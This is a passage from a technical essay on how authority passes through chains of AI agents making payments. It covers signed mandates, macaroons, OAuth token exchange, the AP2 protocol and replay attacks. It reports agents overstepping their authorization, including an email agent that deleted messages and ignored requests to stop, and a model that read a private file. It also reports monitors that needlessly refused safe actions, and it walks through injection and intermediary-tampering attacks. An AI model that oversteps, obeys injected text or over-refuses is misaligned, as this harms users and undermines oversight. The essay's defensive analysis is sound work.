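| Memory | It stores the full record beside the short note | "Supplier B, €950: unverified approval, claim 17." |
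| Payment subagent | It reads the record instead of relying on the note, and asks Dana | "Claim 17 is still unverified. I have asked Dana." |
| Payment software, once Dana confirms | It opens claim 18, with Dana as speaker and her answer as evidence | "Dana approved €950 for supplier B on Wednesday (claim 18)." |

The text puts "unverified" directly beside the approval because a caveat at the end had less effect in Hu's tests. If a summarizer drops the claim number, the subagent should treat the approval as unverified. A missing status must never count as verification, because then a claim would look more credible once its record was lost. The record only shows what the subagent knows about the approval, and whether to pay depends on the limits and on who can confirm it.

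A "verified" status also needs to include what was checked. If somebody has checked only that the email came from supplier B, the status should read "sender confirmed, approval unverified".

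## Replacing relayed claims with signed mandates and tokens

The record for claim 17 is only as trustworthy as the company software that keeps it. That can be enough inside one company, but a bank or another company's agent can't inspect that software. The orchestrator can instead deliver Dana's permission as a signed record of the request, which the recipient can check without inspecting the software or trusting any agent that carried the record. Payment systems call such a record a mandate.

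### Keyed hashes and digital signatures

Both methods use a hash, a short fingerprint that software computes from a message. Changing "€800" to "€950" in the message produces a completely different hash. A plain hash doesn't show who wrote the message, because anyone can compute it.

A keyed hash, usually HMAC, mixes a secret key into the computation. Someone without the key can't produce the right value for an altered message. But the recipient needs the same key to check the value, so the recipient could also have produced it. A digital signature avoids this by using two keys. The signer keeps a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, which can't create signatures.

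| | Keyed hash | Digital signature |
|---|---|---|
| Who can create a valid one | Everyone who holds the shared key | Whoever holds the private key |
| Who can check it | Everyone who holds the shared key | Anyone who has the public key |
| What a valid one shows | Some holder of the key produced this message | The holder of this private key signed this message |

Both methods show which key was used, but not who used it. If the orchestrator can use Dana's private key, it can put her valid signature on "I approve €950" even if she hasn't approved it. The choice of algorithm therefore matters less than where the key is kept and what has to happen before it can be used to sign.

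### Macaroons and the €800 limit

A macaroon is a token whose holder can add restrictions but can't remove existing ones. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues introduced the design in 2014 for cloud services and called each restriction a caveat.

Suppose the company's payment software has a secret key K. It creates a macaroon for Dana with an identifier and her approval limit, and the app she uses then adds the limit from her request:

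s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier)

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "amount ≤ €2,000")

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "amount ≤ €800")

Each result becomes the key for the next step. Dana's app gives the orchestrator the identifier, both caveats and s₂, but not s₀ or s₁. The orchestrator can add the caveat "supplier is B", compute s₃ from s₂ and pass the macaroon to the payment subagent. When the subagent requests a payment, the payment software recomputes the chain from K, compares the result with s₃ and checks that the payment satisfies every caveat.

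The orchestrator would need s₁ to delete the €800 caveat or change it to €950, and it has no practical way to compute s₁ from s₂. It can add "amount ≤ €950" and the chain will still be valid, but the payment must also satisfy the €800 caveat. An agent can therefore lower the ceiling but not raise it, and no central service has to approve each handoff.

This protection fails if an agent gets hold of an earlier version. If Dana's app leaves s₁ in a log that the orchestrator can read, the orchestrator can build a new chain without the €800 limit. The chain also doesn't show who added each caveat, and only a holder of K can check it. The payment subagent has no copy of K, so it can't tell whether a macaroon is genuine until it presents it to the payment software.

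A macaroon can also require proof from another service. For the €950 invoice, the payment software could issue one that allows payments of up to €1,000, with a caveat that the company's approval system must confirm the invoice. The subagent would have to attach a second macaroon from the approval system, which would issue it only after Dana approved the invoice. The orchestrator's sentence "Dana approved €950" would not satisfy the caveat.

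Macaroons protect a limit but don't help anyone choose it. Zhou and Zhang describe a system, CAPMAS, that selects permissions by how closely their meaning matches the task and then puts them into macaroons. If CAPMAS selects "all suppliers" when Dana meant only three, the macaroon will still allow access to all of them.

### Who is acting for whom in OAuth

OAuth is a common standard for giving an application limited access to an online account without sharing the password. In a chain, the payment subagent may need a different token from the one the orchestrator has. OAuth Token Exchange (RFC 8693), published by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues in 2020, lets a program trade one token for another at an authorization server, the service that issues tokens.

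The program submits a subject token, which identifies Dana, the person it represents, and can add an actor token, which identifies the program itself. The server can then issue a token that names only Dana, so the program appears to be her. The standard calls this impersonation. In delegation, the new token names both Dana and the program. Delegation suits agent chains better because the payment service can see that an agent is acting and which one.

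| Field in the new token | Content | Effect on the payment service's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Dana | Identifies whose authority the agent is using |
| Actor | Payment subagent | Identifies the agent making the request |
| Actor inside that actor | Orchestrator | None; it is a record of who acted earlier |
| Scope | Pay invoices | Limits what the token permits |
| Expiry | Thursday 15:00 | Ends the token's validity |

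Each exchange can nest the previous actor inside the new one, so the token can record a long chain. But under the standard, only the outermost actor counts in access decisions. The payment service can refuse the payment subagent, but it isn't supposed to refuse a request because the orchestrator handled it earlier. The nested record is mainly useful to an auditor, who has to trust the authorization server because it signs the whole token and the earlier actors don't sign their own entries.

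The nested record also doesn't keep the scope from growing. The authorization server's policy sets the new token's scope, so a badly configured server could give the subagent more access than the orchestrator had. Cancelling the old token doesn't automatically cancel the new one, so if Dana withdraws her request, the company has to make sure every token derived from it stops working.

A scope such as "pay invoices" also omits the €800 limit. *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* points to two later OAuth standards that can help. Rich Authorization Requests lets a token include structured details, such as an amount, and DPoP ties a token to a key so a thief can't use the token without the key.

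Many deployments have more basic authentication problems. Wei and Xiong cite a 2026 survey of 7,973 live servers using the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. About 41% let anyone use their tools without authentication. The survey also tested 119 servers that used OAuth, and each had at least one authentication flaw.

### Mandates in the Agent Payments Protocol

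Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 as an open standard for purchases by AI agents. Version 0.2 followed in April 2026, and further work on the specification is moving to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which text an agent reads takes control of its behavior. The protocol therefore treats every AI agent as a potential attacker.

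The shopping agent finds products and assembles the purchase. A credential provider, such as a digital wallet, supplies the means of payment, and the merchant's payment processor handles the transaction. The user approves purchases on a "trusted surface", a screen controlled by ordinary software. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* doesn't allow a language model to run this screen.

AP2 divides the user's permission into two mandates. The Checkout Mandate goes to the merchant and covers what the agent may buy. The Payment Mandate goes to the credential provider, the card network and the payment processor, and covers how much the agent may pay and to whom. A mandate is "closed" if it authorizes one specific purchase and "open" if it sets conditions for a purchase the agent will choose later.

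| Who signs | User present | User absent |
|---|---|---|
| Merchant | The contents and price of the purchase | The same |
| Trusted surface, after the user approves | Closed mandates for that purchase | Open mandates that state the conditions and name the agent's key |
| Shopping agent | Nothing | Closed mandates for the purchase it chose |
| Merchant and payment processor | Receipts for acceptance or rejection | The same |

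AP2 is designed for shopping, but the invoice chain could use it if each supplier signed its invoices as a merchant signs a checkout. On Monday, Dana would approve an open Payment Mandate that allows up to €800 per payment to suppliers A, B and C until Friday at 12:00. When supplier B sends a €700 invoice, the agent signs a closed mandate for it and presents both mandates. The €950 invoice fails the amount condition. If a credential provider or merchant can't confirm that a purchase meets the conditions, AP2 lets them ask the user to approve it directly. Dana would then see the €950 invoice herself, and her approval would produce a closed mandate for that invoice alone.

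The merchant must check that the signatures form a valid chain from the user's approval to this purchase, and that the hash in the Checkout Mandate matches the checkout the merchant signed. If the user was absent, the merchant must also check that the purchase meets every condition in the open Checkout Mandate, such as a list of acceptable items. The merchant must reject any condition it doesn't recognize. Ordinary software has to make these checks, even if the merchant uses an AI agent to talk to customers.

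The credential provider and, where there is one, the card network check the €800 limit in the Payment Mandate before they release the payment credential. The merchant doesn't check it, which makes sense because a merchant has little reason to refuse money. Both closed mandates contain the same hash of the merchant's checkout, so nobody can use Dana's permission to pay for one purchase to pay for another.

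The trusted surface can sign with a digital credential that an outside issuer gives the user. Alternatively, the company that provides the agent can ask the user for approval and sign with its own key. In that case, the merchant relies on the provider's report that the user approved, which is still a relayed claim. This report is much more reliable than an orchestrator's statement, because the provider must keep the signing key away from the agent and ask the user through the trusted surface.

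AP2's specification doesn't cover delegation from one shopping agent to another. A company with an orchestrator and a payment subagent can work around this by naming the subagent's key in the open mandate. The orchestrator can then pass the mandate to the subagent but can't use it itself.

Card networks are working on the same problem. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that EMVCo, which manages technical standards for card payments, is developing a way for merchants, card issuers and networks to see what a consumer authorized an agent to do. They don't routinely exchange this information today.

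### Using a genuine mandate twice or in the wrong place

An attacker who can't forge a mandate may be able to reuse a real one. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) examines two weaknesses in how AP2 mandates could work in practice. The first is replay, which means submitting the same mandate again. Even without an attacker, if the payment subagent pays €700 and never receives the reply, it may retry and pay twice. The second is a failure of context binding, in which a mandate for one task or merchant is accepted for another.

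The researchers, who work at eBay, built a checking service and ran simulated attacks against four versions of it.

| What the service checks | Stops repeats in the same context | Stops use in another context |
|---|---|---|
| Signature and expiry | No | No |
| Signature, expiry and single use | Yes | No |
| Signature, expiry and context | No | Yes |
| All of these | Yes | Yes |

A single-use rule doesn't stop a thief who uses the mandate elsewhere first. To bind a mandate to its context, the service puts a hash of the task, agent, merchant and scope inside the signed mandate. When a request arrives, the service recomputes the hash from what it can observe and compares the two. To prevent reuse, it checks and records each mandate's unique number in one step, so two simultaneous copies can't both succeed.

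The full version stopped every attack and the basic version stopped none. This contrast follows from the test design, since the attacks targeted exactly the checks that the basic version lacked. The middle rows are more informative because they show that neither check can replace the other. The added overhead was small. Verification took about 3.8 milliseconds at 10,000 transactions per second, and the list of used numbers peaked at around 12 MB.

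The service keeps that list short by storing each number for only about a minute and rejecting mandates older than that. This works for a closed mandate that the agent signs just before paying, but not for Dana's open mandate, which has to stay valid until Friday. For the open mandate, the verifier needs a running total of what the agent has spent.

Lan and colleagues studied the first version of AP2. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) reports that version 0.2 added defenses against replay. A closed mandate now contains a hash of its open mandate, and only the agent whose key is named in the open mandate can sign the closed one. The rule against spending twice is weaker. A shopping agent must not sign a second overlapping closed mandate until it has a receipt rejecting the first, but credential providers, networks and processors only "MAY" reject overlapping mandates.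 The firm duty therefore falls on the shopping agent, which the protocol treats as a potential attacker. AP2 suggests that ordinary software control the agent's key and check each mandate before signing. The company should also choose a credential provider that rejects overlapping mandates.

### Permission for one operation

An agent can usually use an OAuth token or macaroon more than once. A hijacked subagent with a valid macaroon for payments up to €800 could make many such payments before the macaroon expires, unless the payment software counts them. *SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving the agent no reusable permission. The agent proposes an operation, and the user signs a grant for exactly that operation. A separate program, the custodian, holds the bank key, checks the grant and makes the payment. The agent receives only the result.

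Under this design, a hijacked payment subagent could only propose bad payments. Yu and colleagues prove six of their seven security properties under standard cryptographic assumptions. The seventh, protecting the key while it is in the custodian's memory, requires special hardware. Yu and colleagues also let another agent sign in place of the user if that agent has its own authority. In the invoice chain, this would recreate the original problem, because the orchestrator could sign for €950 but has no authority to raise Dana's limit.

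In *Provable Authority*, Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) describe a similar separation in a product sold by their company, ChainIT. An agent gets one credential for research and proposals, and payment systems must not accept it as permission to pay. Each payment needs a separate single-use credential that names the exact transaction. The paper doesn't test this architecture.

### When a trusted intermediary changes €120 to €9,000

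The Agent2Agent protocol lets agents from different companies exchange messages and tasks. Wei and Xiong point out that its signed "agent cards" identify an agent but don't limit the authority that other agents pass to it. *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* tested what happens when developers add information that sets such limits.

The test used an invented medical claim. A client asked a patient's agent to arrange a reimbursement, and the request went from that agent to a hospital's agent and then to an insurer's agent. Each agent signed its own messages with a private key. The original authorization, including the maximum amount, was kept in a separate record protected by a keyed hash. All the agents that created or checked the record shared one key.

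The researchers tried 15 kinds of attack, and the system rejected 14. The exception was the widened scope described earlier, which one component accepted because it doesn't compare successive grants. An outsider without the shared key could not have inserted that scope into a complete request.

In a separate test, the hospital's agent was the attacker. It changed the maximum from €120 to €9,000, recomputed the keyed hash with the shared key, and signed a new request with its own private key. The request passed every check, and the insurer's agent accepted it. The keyed hash worked as designed, because it shows only that someone with the shared key produced the record, and the hospital's agent had that key.

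If the patient's agent had signed the €120 limit with its own private key, the hospital's agent couldn't have changed it without invalidating the signature. To check the signature, the insurer would have needed only the patient's agent's public key. But an agent could still sign a grant wider than the one it received. Its signature would be genuine, so the insurer could trace the grant to the right agent without noticing that it exceeded the authority that agent had been given.

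| Failure | Signature from the original source | Comparing each grant with the previous one |
|---|---|---|
| An intermediary rewrites the original limit | Detects it | May miss it, because the intermediary can make the whole record consistent |
| An agent grants more than it received | Misses it | Detects it |

If a company's agents shared one key, its orchestrator could change Dana's €800 to €950 in a record that the payment subagent would accept. Giving each agent its own private key prevents this, and the payment software can compare the grants.

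The full set of protections took a median of 5.11 milliseconds per request, compared with 0.02 without them, and one request in 20 took more than about 13 milliseconds. The data sent grew from 0.5 kB to 3.87 kB. These figures come from one computer and exclude network delays. Still, a model's reply typically takes much longer than five milliseconds, so the added delay is a poor reason to leave the protections out.

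The prototype kept its lists of used requests in memory and lost them whenever it restarted, so a recent request could have been accepted again after a restart. The researchers also didn't test two copies of a request arriving at once. A real payment service would need both a record of used requests that survives a restart and the one-step check that Lan and colleagues use.

### Seven checks before paying

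These designs suggest a common list of checks. The table applies it to supplier B's €700 invoice.

| Check | What the payment software asks | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Signer | Is the signature valid, and may Dana approve invoices? | Anyone with a key could write a mandate |
| 2. Content | Do the invoice number, amount and account match what she signed? | A fraudster could replace the account after she approved |
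| 3. Scope | Does every grant in the chain allow €700 to supplier B? | An agent could pass on more than it received |
| 4. Recipient | Is the mandate meant for this software, and does the sender have the key it names? | A thief could use a stolen copy |
| 5. Expiry | Is it before Thursday at 15:00? | An old permission could pay a new invoice |
| 6. Reuse | Has anyone already used this permission for this invoice? | A retry could pay the supplier twice |
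| 7. Revocation | Has Dana or the company withdrawn the permission? | Payments could continue after she cancelled |

The software should refuse the payment if any check fails. It should also confirm that all the documents belong to the same transaction, because a genuine mandate and a genuine request could come from different tasks and still pass their individual checks.

The software checks at the sixth step whether Dana's mandate has already been used, but it should record the new use only after the seventh. Otherwise, someone could use up the mandate by submitting it with a request that will fail. Just before paying, the software has to check for reuse again and record the payment in a single operation, in case another copy of the mandate has arrived in the meantime.

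Every party that relies on the mandate should check it independently, because "the bank has already verified this" is just another relayed claim. This is one of Aviv and colleagues' eight requirements for AP2. The checking software should send its result directly to the payment software. If the subagent's model had to read "signature valid" in a message, a supplier could fake the result by putting the same words in an invoice.

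Revocation is the hardest of the seven because the mandate doesn't change when Dana withdraws it. Her signature remains valid, so the verifier has to learn of the withdrawal from another source. AP2's list of checks for merchants doesn't mention withdrawal. AP2 recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows, which limits the damage but doesn't let Dana stop a payment made before then.

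A verifier can check with a central service before every payment, but then no payment goes through when the service is down. Or it can keep a recent copy of the list of withdrawn permissions, which may be slightly out of date. Blackburn and colleagues use both, accepting a recent copy for minor transactions and checking with the live service for serious ones. For Dana's company, a copy from the last few minutes might be enough for a €40 payment to a regular supplier, while €950 to a new account would justify a live check.

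Withdrawing one permission shouldn't cancel unrelated ones. Zhou and Zhang describe VERA, which represents delegations as a network of links. If someone removes one link, an agent further along keeps its access as long as another valid path leads to it. Similarly, the company's separate grant for electricity bills would remain valid after Dana's cancellation.

### What a valid signature can't show

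A signature protects the text of a mandate but not how people and programs interpret it. AP2's documentation, for example, defines the limit for a single payment as a whole number of cents, but one of its examples gives the maximum as 100.50 dollars. A mandate that followed the definition would express Dana's €800 limit as 80000. A program that followed the example would read this as €80,000, and the signature would still be valid.

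Dana may also sign something she hasn't understood. The shopping agent drafts the mandate, and the trusted surface only has to display the draft accurately. If the draft covers six suppliers and she meant three, she has to notice the difference. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Subjects, Not Authors*, studied a similar problem in data sharing between companies, where an agent drafts the rules and a person approves them. They made 90 planned edits to a sample agreement, and 75 changed what it permitted or required. Six of those 75 changed only how the system classified a data field, which altered who could do what without changing the text of the rules. A tool that compared old and new versions of the text let all six through.

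The researchers designed these edits as tests, so 75 out of 90 doesn't show how often real drafts mislead people. The six classification changes are still a useful warning for anyone writing mandates. If Dana signs "pay registered suppliers" and someone later adds a fraudster to the register, her signature covers payments to the fraudster. A mandate that lists the suppliers and their bank accounts is longer, but nobody can change its meaning by editing another file.

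A signature also can't show that a payment serves Dana's purpose. Aviv and colleagues found 48 possible threats to AP2 version 0.2 and rated eight as high risk in at least one type of deployment. They found no complete public deployment, so they built their own and carried out attacks covering all eight. They conclude that if someone manipulates the information the agent sees beforehand, valid signatures don't ensure that a purchase reflects what the user wanted. Lan and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their system, which can't stop a legitimate agent that has been tricked into obtaining and using a valid mandate.

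AP2 uses the mandate's conditions to limit the cost of poor choices an agent may make. With an €800 limit and three permitted suppliers, a manipulated agent could still pay supplier B €700 for a delivery that never arrived. The supplier's signature would show that it issued the invoice, and Dana's would show that she allowed payments of that size. Under the law, such signatures may determine who bears the loss, as verification does for bank orders, but someone would still have to check the warehouse to find out whether the goods arrived.

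## How far a subagent should distrust its orchestrator

Once mandates are in place, the payment software can refuse anything Dana did not sign for. But the payment subagent mostly handles requests that fall within what she signed. These come through the orchestrator, and the subagent still has to decide how readily to follow them.

### Three positions

Under full trust, the subagent treats the orchestrator as it would treat the user. This is more often a default than a stated policy. OpenAI's Model Spec, read literally, leads to it because the orchestrator's task arrives in the user slot, although the clause that lets only the "original" user change the scope weighs against that reading. The best argument for full trust is that the orchestrator has read Dana's messages and the subagent has only a summary. Constant doubt would also defeat the purpose of delegating. Anthropic's *Build an orchestration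 mode* shows developers how to add a switch that gives a model standing consent to split every substantial request among parallel subagents. Someone who turns this on doesn't want 20 subagents asking whether to start, but they haven't consented to a higher payment limit.

OpenAI tells models to obey users and operators except when an instruction falls into specific harmful categories, and a subagent would apply the same exceptions even to an orchestrator it fully trusts.

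Zero trust is a security approach in which a system checks each access explicitly instead of trusting whatever is already inside the network. *Agent-ZTA* (Khan and Syed, 2026) applies it to chains of agents by requiring a new decision for every protected operation, even if an earlier one was approved. Its main argument is that an agent can become untrustworthy mid-task while every credential in the chain remains valid.

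The third position is trust up to the ceiling, where the subagent follows the orchestrator's directions within the limits its principals have set and requires proof for anything beyond them. Claude Code's subagents work roughly this way. They act on the orchestrator's messages within their own permission settings but don't count those messages as the user's approval. *Bounded Agents* has a stricter version, in which no message between agents can change a limit.

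| Position | €700 invoice from supplier B | "Dana approved €950" | €700 request from a hijacked orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full trust | Pay | Pay | Pay |
| Zero trust | Pay after a check | Hold until Dana confirms | Hold if monitoring has noticed the hijacking, otherwise pay |
| Trust up to the ceiling | Pay | Hold until Dana confirms | Pay |

Full trust fails on the €950 invoice because it lets the orchestrator use authority that Dana never gave it. The other two positions differ only in the last column, and they can be combined. Software can check every request in a few milliseconds, while the subagent's model follows ordinary directions without objection. Asking Dana to verify every invoice might take her as much work as paying them herself.

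### Orchestrators that overstep without an attack

A subagent can have reason to distrust an orchestrator that nobody has hijacked. Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action, and the first two are overeager behavior and honest mistakes. An overeager agent understands the goal and tries to help, but it uses a credential it happened to find or deletes something that seemed to be in the way.

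SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) recounts how an OpenClaw agent deleted emails without its user's approval. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked the agent to suggest which emails to delete or archive and to do nothing until she said so. The same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. On her much larger real inbox, the agent apparently lost the instruction to wait when it condensed its context. It began deleting emails and ignored her messages telling it to stop. If that agent had been an orchestrator with an email subagent, the subagent would have received an ordinary instruction to delete some emails.

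In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents exceed their authorization. (This team, from Northeastern, Carnegie Mellon and UNC-Chapel Hill, is separate from the one that tested models on many-level rankings.) They collected 44 documented cases in which an agent exceeded its instructions, then expanded them into 286 tasks. Each task has an "authorization contract" that specifies the user's instruction, the criteria for completing it, and the actions that would exceed it. In one task, the agent may consult a programming forum about an error but may not post there under the user's name.

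An agent could always finish the task by a permitted route, but the test environment left the forbidden route open too. A simulated user answered questions but never volunteered where the limits were. Four models attempted every task once at each of two levels of reasoning effort in each of three agent programs, for a total of 6,864 runs. Another model judged the results, and a human who checked 100 of them agreed with 97% of its verdicts on authorization.

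Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort in OpenAI's software had the lowest rate, 10.5%, and GLM 5.3 in the same software had the highest, 26.6%. More reasoning made almost no difference to the overall rate, which was 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high. Even among completed runs, 19.1% included a forbidden action.

The most relevant result for a subagent comes from 87 matched pairs of tasks, in which one version contained a malicious instruction and the other an ordinary pressure. Agents overstepped in 17.6% of the malicious versions and 23.5% of the ordinary ones. The ordinary versions involved no tampering, so a subagent that looks only for signs of tampering would find none.

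The 19.2% is not a rate for everyday work, because the researchers built the tasks around situations that had already led agents astray, which raises the figure, and counted only the forbidden actions listed in each contract, which lowers it. They also tested single agents rather than orchestrators with subagents. But like those agents, an orchestrator works for a user, and giving it subagents is unlikely to make it more careful.

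Agents that asked the user something before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. The gap remained after adjusting for model, software, effort and subject area, but this doesn't prove that asking caused the lower rate. The simulated user also always answered and always refused forbidden proposals, while a real user may be unavailable.

### Which subagent the orchestrator believes

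An orchestrator can also go wrong by trusting the wrong subagent. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, gave orchestrators four subagents each. One had a risky goal, such as following a malicious instruction hidden in the task, and the other three were on the user's side. The orchestrator couldn't change files itself, so it had to choose which subagents to consult and which to let act. It saw a label for each subagent, which in some tasks misstated the subagent's model, its tier or whether it belonged to the orchestrator's model family. The study covers 27,826 valid runs on 16 combinations of orchestrator and agent software.

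The orchestrator obtained the risky subagent's response in 25.9% of tasks when the family labels were true and in 74.6% when they were reversed. The share of tasks in which the risky response determined what the system did rose from 18.1% to 25.3%. In the paper's worked examples, the mix of models behind the labels also changes, so the labels may not account for the whole increase.

Orchestrators acted on the risky response in 72.0% of cases where another subagent contradicted it, averaged across the 16 systems, with a range of 48.0% to 100%. The 72.0% figure covers a small part of the data. The paper reports 760 runs, under 3% of the total, in which a risky subagent kept its authority after a contradiction. When orchestrators chose which subagents to consult, 73.2% of tasks produced no evidence against any response, and 48.8% still produced none when orchestrators had to consult all four.

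When all four were consulted and one response recommended something dangerous, a safer response was available in 84.0% of tasks but determined the outcome in only 25.0%.

Suppose the orchestrator tells the payment subagent that "the invoice-reading agent has checked this one". The payment subagent should give this remark little weight, because it doesn't know whether the orchestrator chose that agent because of its track record or only because of its label, or whether another agent disagreed.

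When Mao and colleagues proved the labels genuine, using one orchestrator in three agent programs, final harm rose in all three, by 0.2 to 6.5 points. Hiding the labels improved 20 of 24 measurements, although final harm rose slightly in two of the three programs. A signature can show which agent sent a message, but the orchestrator seems to have taken it as a reason to believe the message.

The risk spread in 13.4% of tasks when the orchestrator corrected its choice before the first action, and in 56.5% when it did so afterwards. A payment subagent with doubts should therefore raise them before it pays. It also shouldn't rely on the orchestrator to act on them, because these orchestrators often carried on after a contradiction.

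### Authority given and authority usable now

Khan and Syed make the useful distinction between what an agent has been given and what it may use at the moment. They write D for the most that a chain of delegation allows an agent to do, and E(t) for the part it may exercise at time t. The basic rule is:

E(t) ⊆ D

The usable part is never larger than the original grant, but it can shrink without anyone cancelling a credential. To be in E(t), an operation has to pass four tests:

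- It is within D.
- The agent's own condition permits it.
- The condition of every relevant agent above it permits it.
- The branch of work it belongs to is not under a restriction that excludes it.

The third test covers how suspicion about an orchestrator affects its subagents. The company decides in advance which agents matter for which operations. In the paper's example, if there is trouble with an agent two levels up, the last agent loses permission to write but can still read.

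For the invoice chain, one possible policy looks like this:

| What the company's software has on record | Look up invoices | Pay Dana's invoices up to €800 | Pay electricity bills |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agents normal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Orchestrator under suspicion | Yes | No | Yes |
| No recent report on the orchestrator | Yes | No | Yes |
| Payment subagent under suspicion | Yes | No | No |

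The subagent can still pay the electricity bills when it suspects the orchestrator, because the company granted that permission directly and the subagent checks the bills against a source the company chose. The third row follows from a rule that the subagent never treats a missing or outdated report as a sign that nothing is wrong. That rule is safe, but it stops Dana's payments whenever the monitoring service breaks.

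Suspicion of a subagent can also extend to its orchestrator. If the payment subagent reads a hostile invoice, the software can flag the orchestrator's work on that task for review without treating the orchestrator as compromised in its other work.

Agent-ZTA is a formal model with no experiments. It assumes that a separate detector identifies trouble and reports it correctly. If the detector misses a hijacking, every payment remains allowed, and a false alarm blocks legitimate ones. The model also cannot reverse a payment that went out before the alarm. It does specify what should happen after a credible alarm, which most permission systems do not.

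### Harmful requests below the ceiling

The ceiling limits the damage from a bad orchestrator. Under the limits worked out earlier, the payment subagent can pay only suppliers B and C, at most €800 per invoice, until Thursday at 15:00. But a bad orchestrator could still request payment of 20 invoices of €800, which come to €16,000. With a total budget of €3,000 for the task, the company can lose at most €3,000, and the money can go only to two accounts the company already knows.

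Within those limits, trusting the orchestrator up to the ceiling does not by itself protect against a hijacked one. If it asks the subagent to pay €780 to supplier B, its message is the same as an honest orchestrator's. As with Fei and colleagues' identical records, no model can tell from the text alone which case it faces.

This is a serious weakness, but zero trust has it too unless there is some other source of information. A checkpoint that verifies Dana's signature, the amount and the supplier will approve the €780 request every time. It would help to know that the orchestrator has just read a suspicious email, or that the same invoice went to another subagent five minutes ago.

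| Possible sign of trouble | Can the payment subagent see it? | Can the surrounding software see it? |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction to skip the log or keep something from Dana | Yes | Only if it reads the messages |
| A new bank account for supplier B | Only if it has the old one | Yes, in the supplier register |
| An invoice that somebody has already paid | Only if it made the payment | Yes |
| The same invoice sent to two subagents | No | Yes |
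| A limit that the orchestrator left out | No | Yes, if it keeps Dana's own words |
| Hostile text that the orchestrator read earlier | No | Yes, if it tracks where text came from |

The subagent is best placed to notice odd wording because it reads every message it gets. Software that can see the whole chain should do almost all the other checks.

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents software of this kind. It labels every agent, tool and database, and records how information moves between them, including from one agent to another. Fixed rules then allow an action, block it or ask the user, depending on the path that led to it. In the paper's tests, the software stopped every benchmark attack without making the agents noticeably worse at their work.

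The design assumes that agents exceed their task only when hostile input prompts them to, which the 19.2% result contradicts. A rule about paths can still catch an honest mistake, since it applies regardless of why the agent took the path. But someone who writes rules with attackers in mind may fail to forbid the paths that an overeager orchestrator takes.

People also disagree about whether the surrounding checks should use AI at all. In March 2026, the programmer Simon Willison wrote that he was unconvinced by AI-based protections against injected instructions because they don't behave the same way every time. He preferred a sandbox that restricts files and network connections by fixed rules. Anthropic has gone further towards AI checks. According to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans have used an automated reviewer by default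 since August 14, 2026.

Willison is right about limits that a company can write down, such as an €800 cap or a list of suppliers. But a fixed rule can't determine whether a €780 invoice makes sense, so a fallible reviewer is better than none for that check, as long as it can only block payments, not approve any above the limit.

### When the subagent is too suspicious

A subagent that sees hijackers everywhere is also a problem. Suppliers do change banks, and managers do send urgent requests at awkward times.

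Suppose a hijacked orchestrator sends 10 of every 10,000 requests. The subagent notices something odd in nine of those ten, but also in 5% of the honest ones. It will raise about 500 false alarms and nine real ones, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are right. These figures are invented, but any rare event produces the same pattern.

The alarms are still useful. About 509 questions to Dana at €2 each would cost roughly €1,000, while nine bad payments of €800 would cost €7,200. A suspicion that is usually wrong can therefore justify asking a question, but not treating the orchestrator as an enemy.

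Anthropic's *trustworthy agents* notes that a user gains little by delegating to an agent that asks about everything, while an agent that never asks may misread what the user wanted. Anthropic trains Claude on ambiguous situations and rewards it for pausing instead of assuming. Needless refusals can be very common. Hu's monitors refused about half or more of the safe actions when the word "unverified" appeared.

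A subagent that concludes its orchestrator is compromised may wrongly refuse work or, worse, ignore a real order to stop because it thinks the order is part of the attack. So a subagent should never treat suspicion as a reason to ignore a restriction. If a suspect orchestrator says "stop paying supplier B", the subagent should stop the payments and tell Dana.

### What suspicion justifies

A subagent that suspects its orchestrator is justified in pausing and reporting. The payment subagent can hold the payment, finish logging one it has already sent, keep the messages that made it suspicious, and continue work that doesn't depend on the orchestrator.

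Suspecting that its orchestrator has been hijacked doesn't authorize a subagent to take countermeasures, such as changing the orchestrator's permissions or telling other subagents to disobey it. Nor does it authorize the subagent to investigate. In one run by Zhang and colleagues, a user asked Gemini 3.8 Flash to find a target figure in its workspace, and it searched outside the workspace and read a private finance file. A subagent that searched the orchestrator's files for proof of a hijacking would also be overstepping, though for a better reason.

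If a subagent gained authority by suspecting its orchestrator, attackers would have a reason to create that suspicion. A supplier's invoice could include a notice that the orchestrator is compromised and that payment instructions now come from a different address. If the subagent believed the notice, pausing would only lose some time, but taking charge would mean acting on the supplier's instructions.

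The subagent's report should go to someone the orchestrator can't block, such as Dana or a contact that the company has named. It should describe what happened and leave the conclusion open:

> I have held a €780 payment to supplier B. The orchestrator asked me to make it without a log entry, which my instructions do not allow. I do not know whether this is a mistake. Nothing has been paid, and I am continuing with the electricity bills.

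A subagent's report against its orchestrator is itself an unverified claim. If such a report automatically shut down the orchestrator, a hijacked subagent could stop the whole chain by accusing an honest orchestrator. In Agent-ZTA, an agent can't supply its own authoritative security status, and the software checks where a report came from before it restricts any agent. The subagent can pause its own work without such a check, because the pause affects only that work.

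The orchestrator can't end the pause by vouching for itself. Dana can confirm the payment, or the company can clear the orchestrator after investigating. In either case, the subagent regains at most the authority it had before. The rule E(t) ⊆ D still holds whether or not the alarm was justified, and the €950 invoice still needs Dana's approval.

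## What strict ceilings cost and how to reduce the cost

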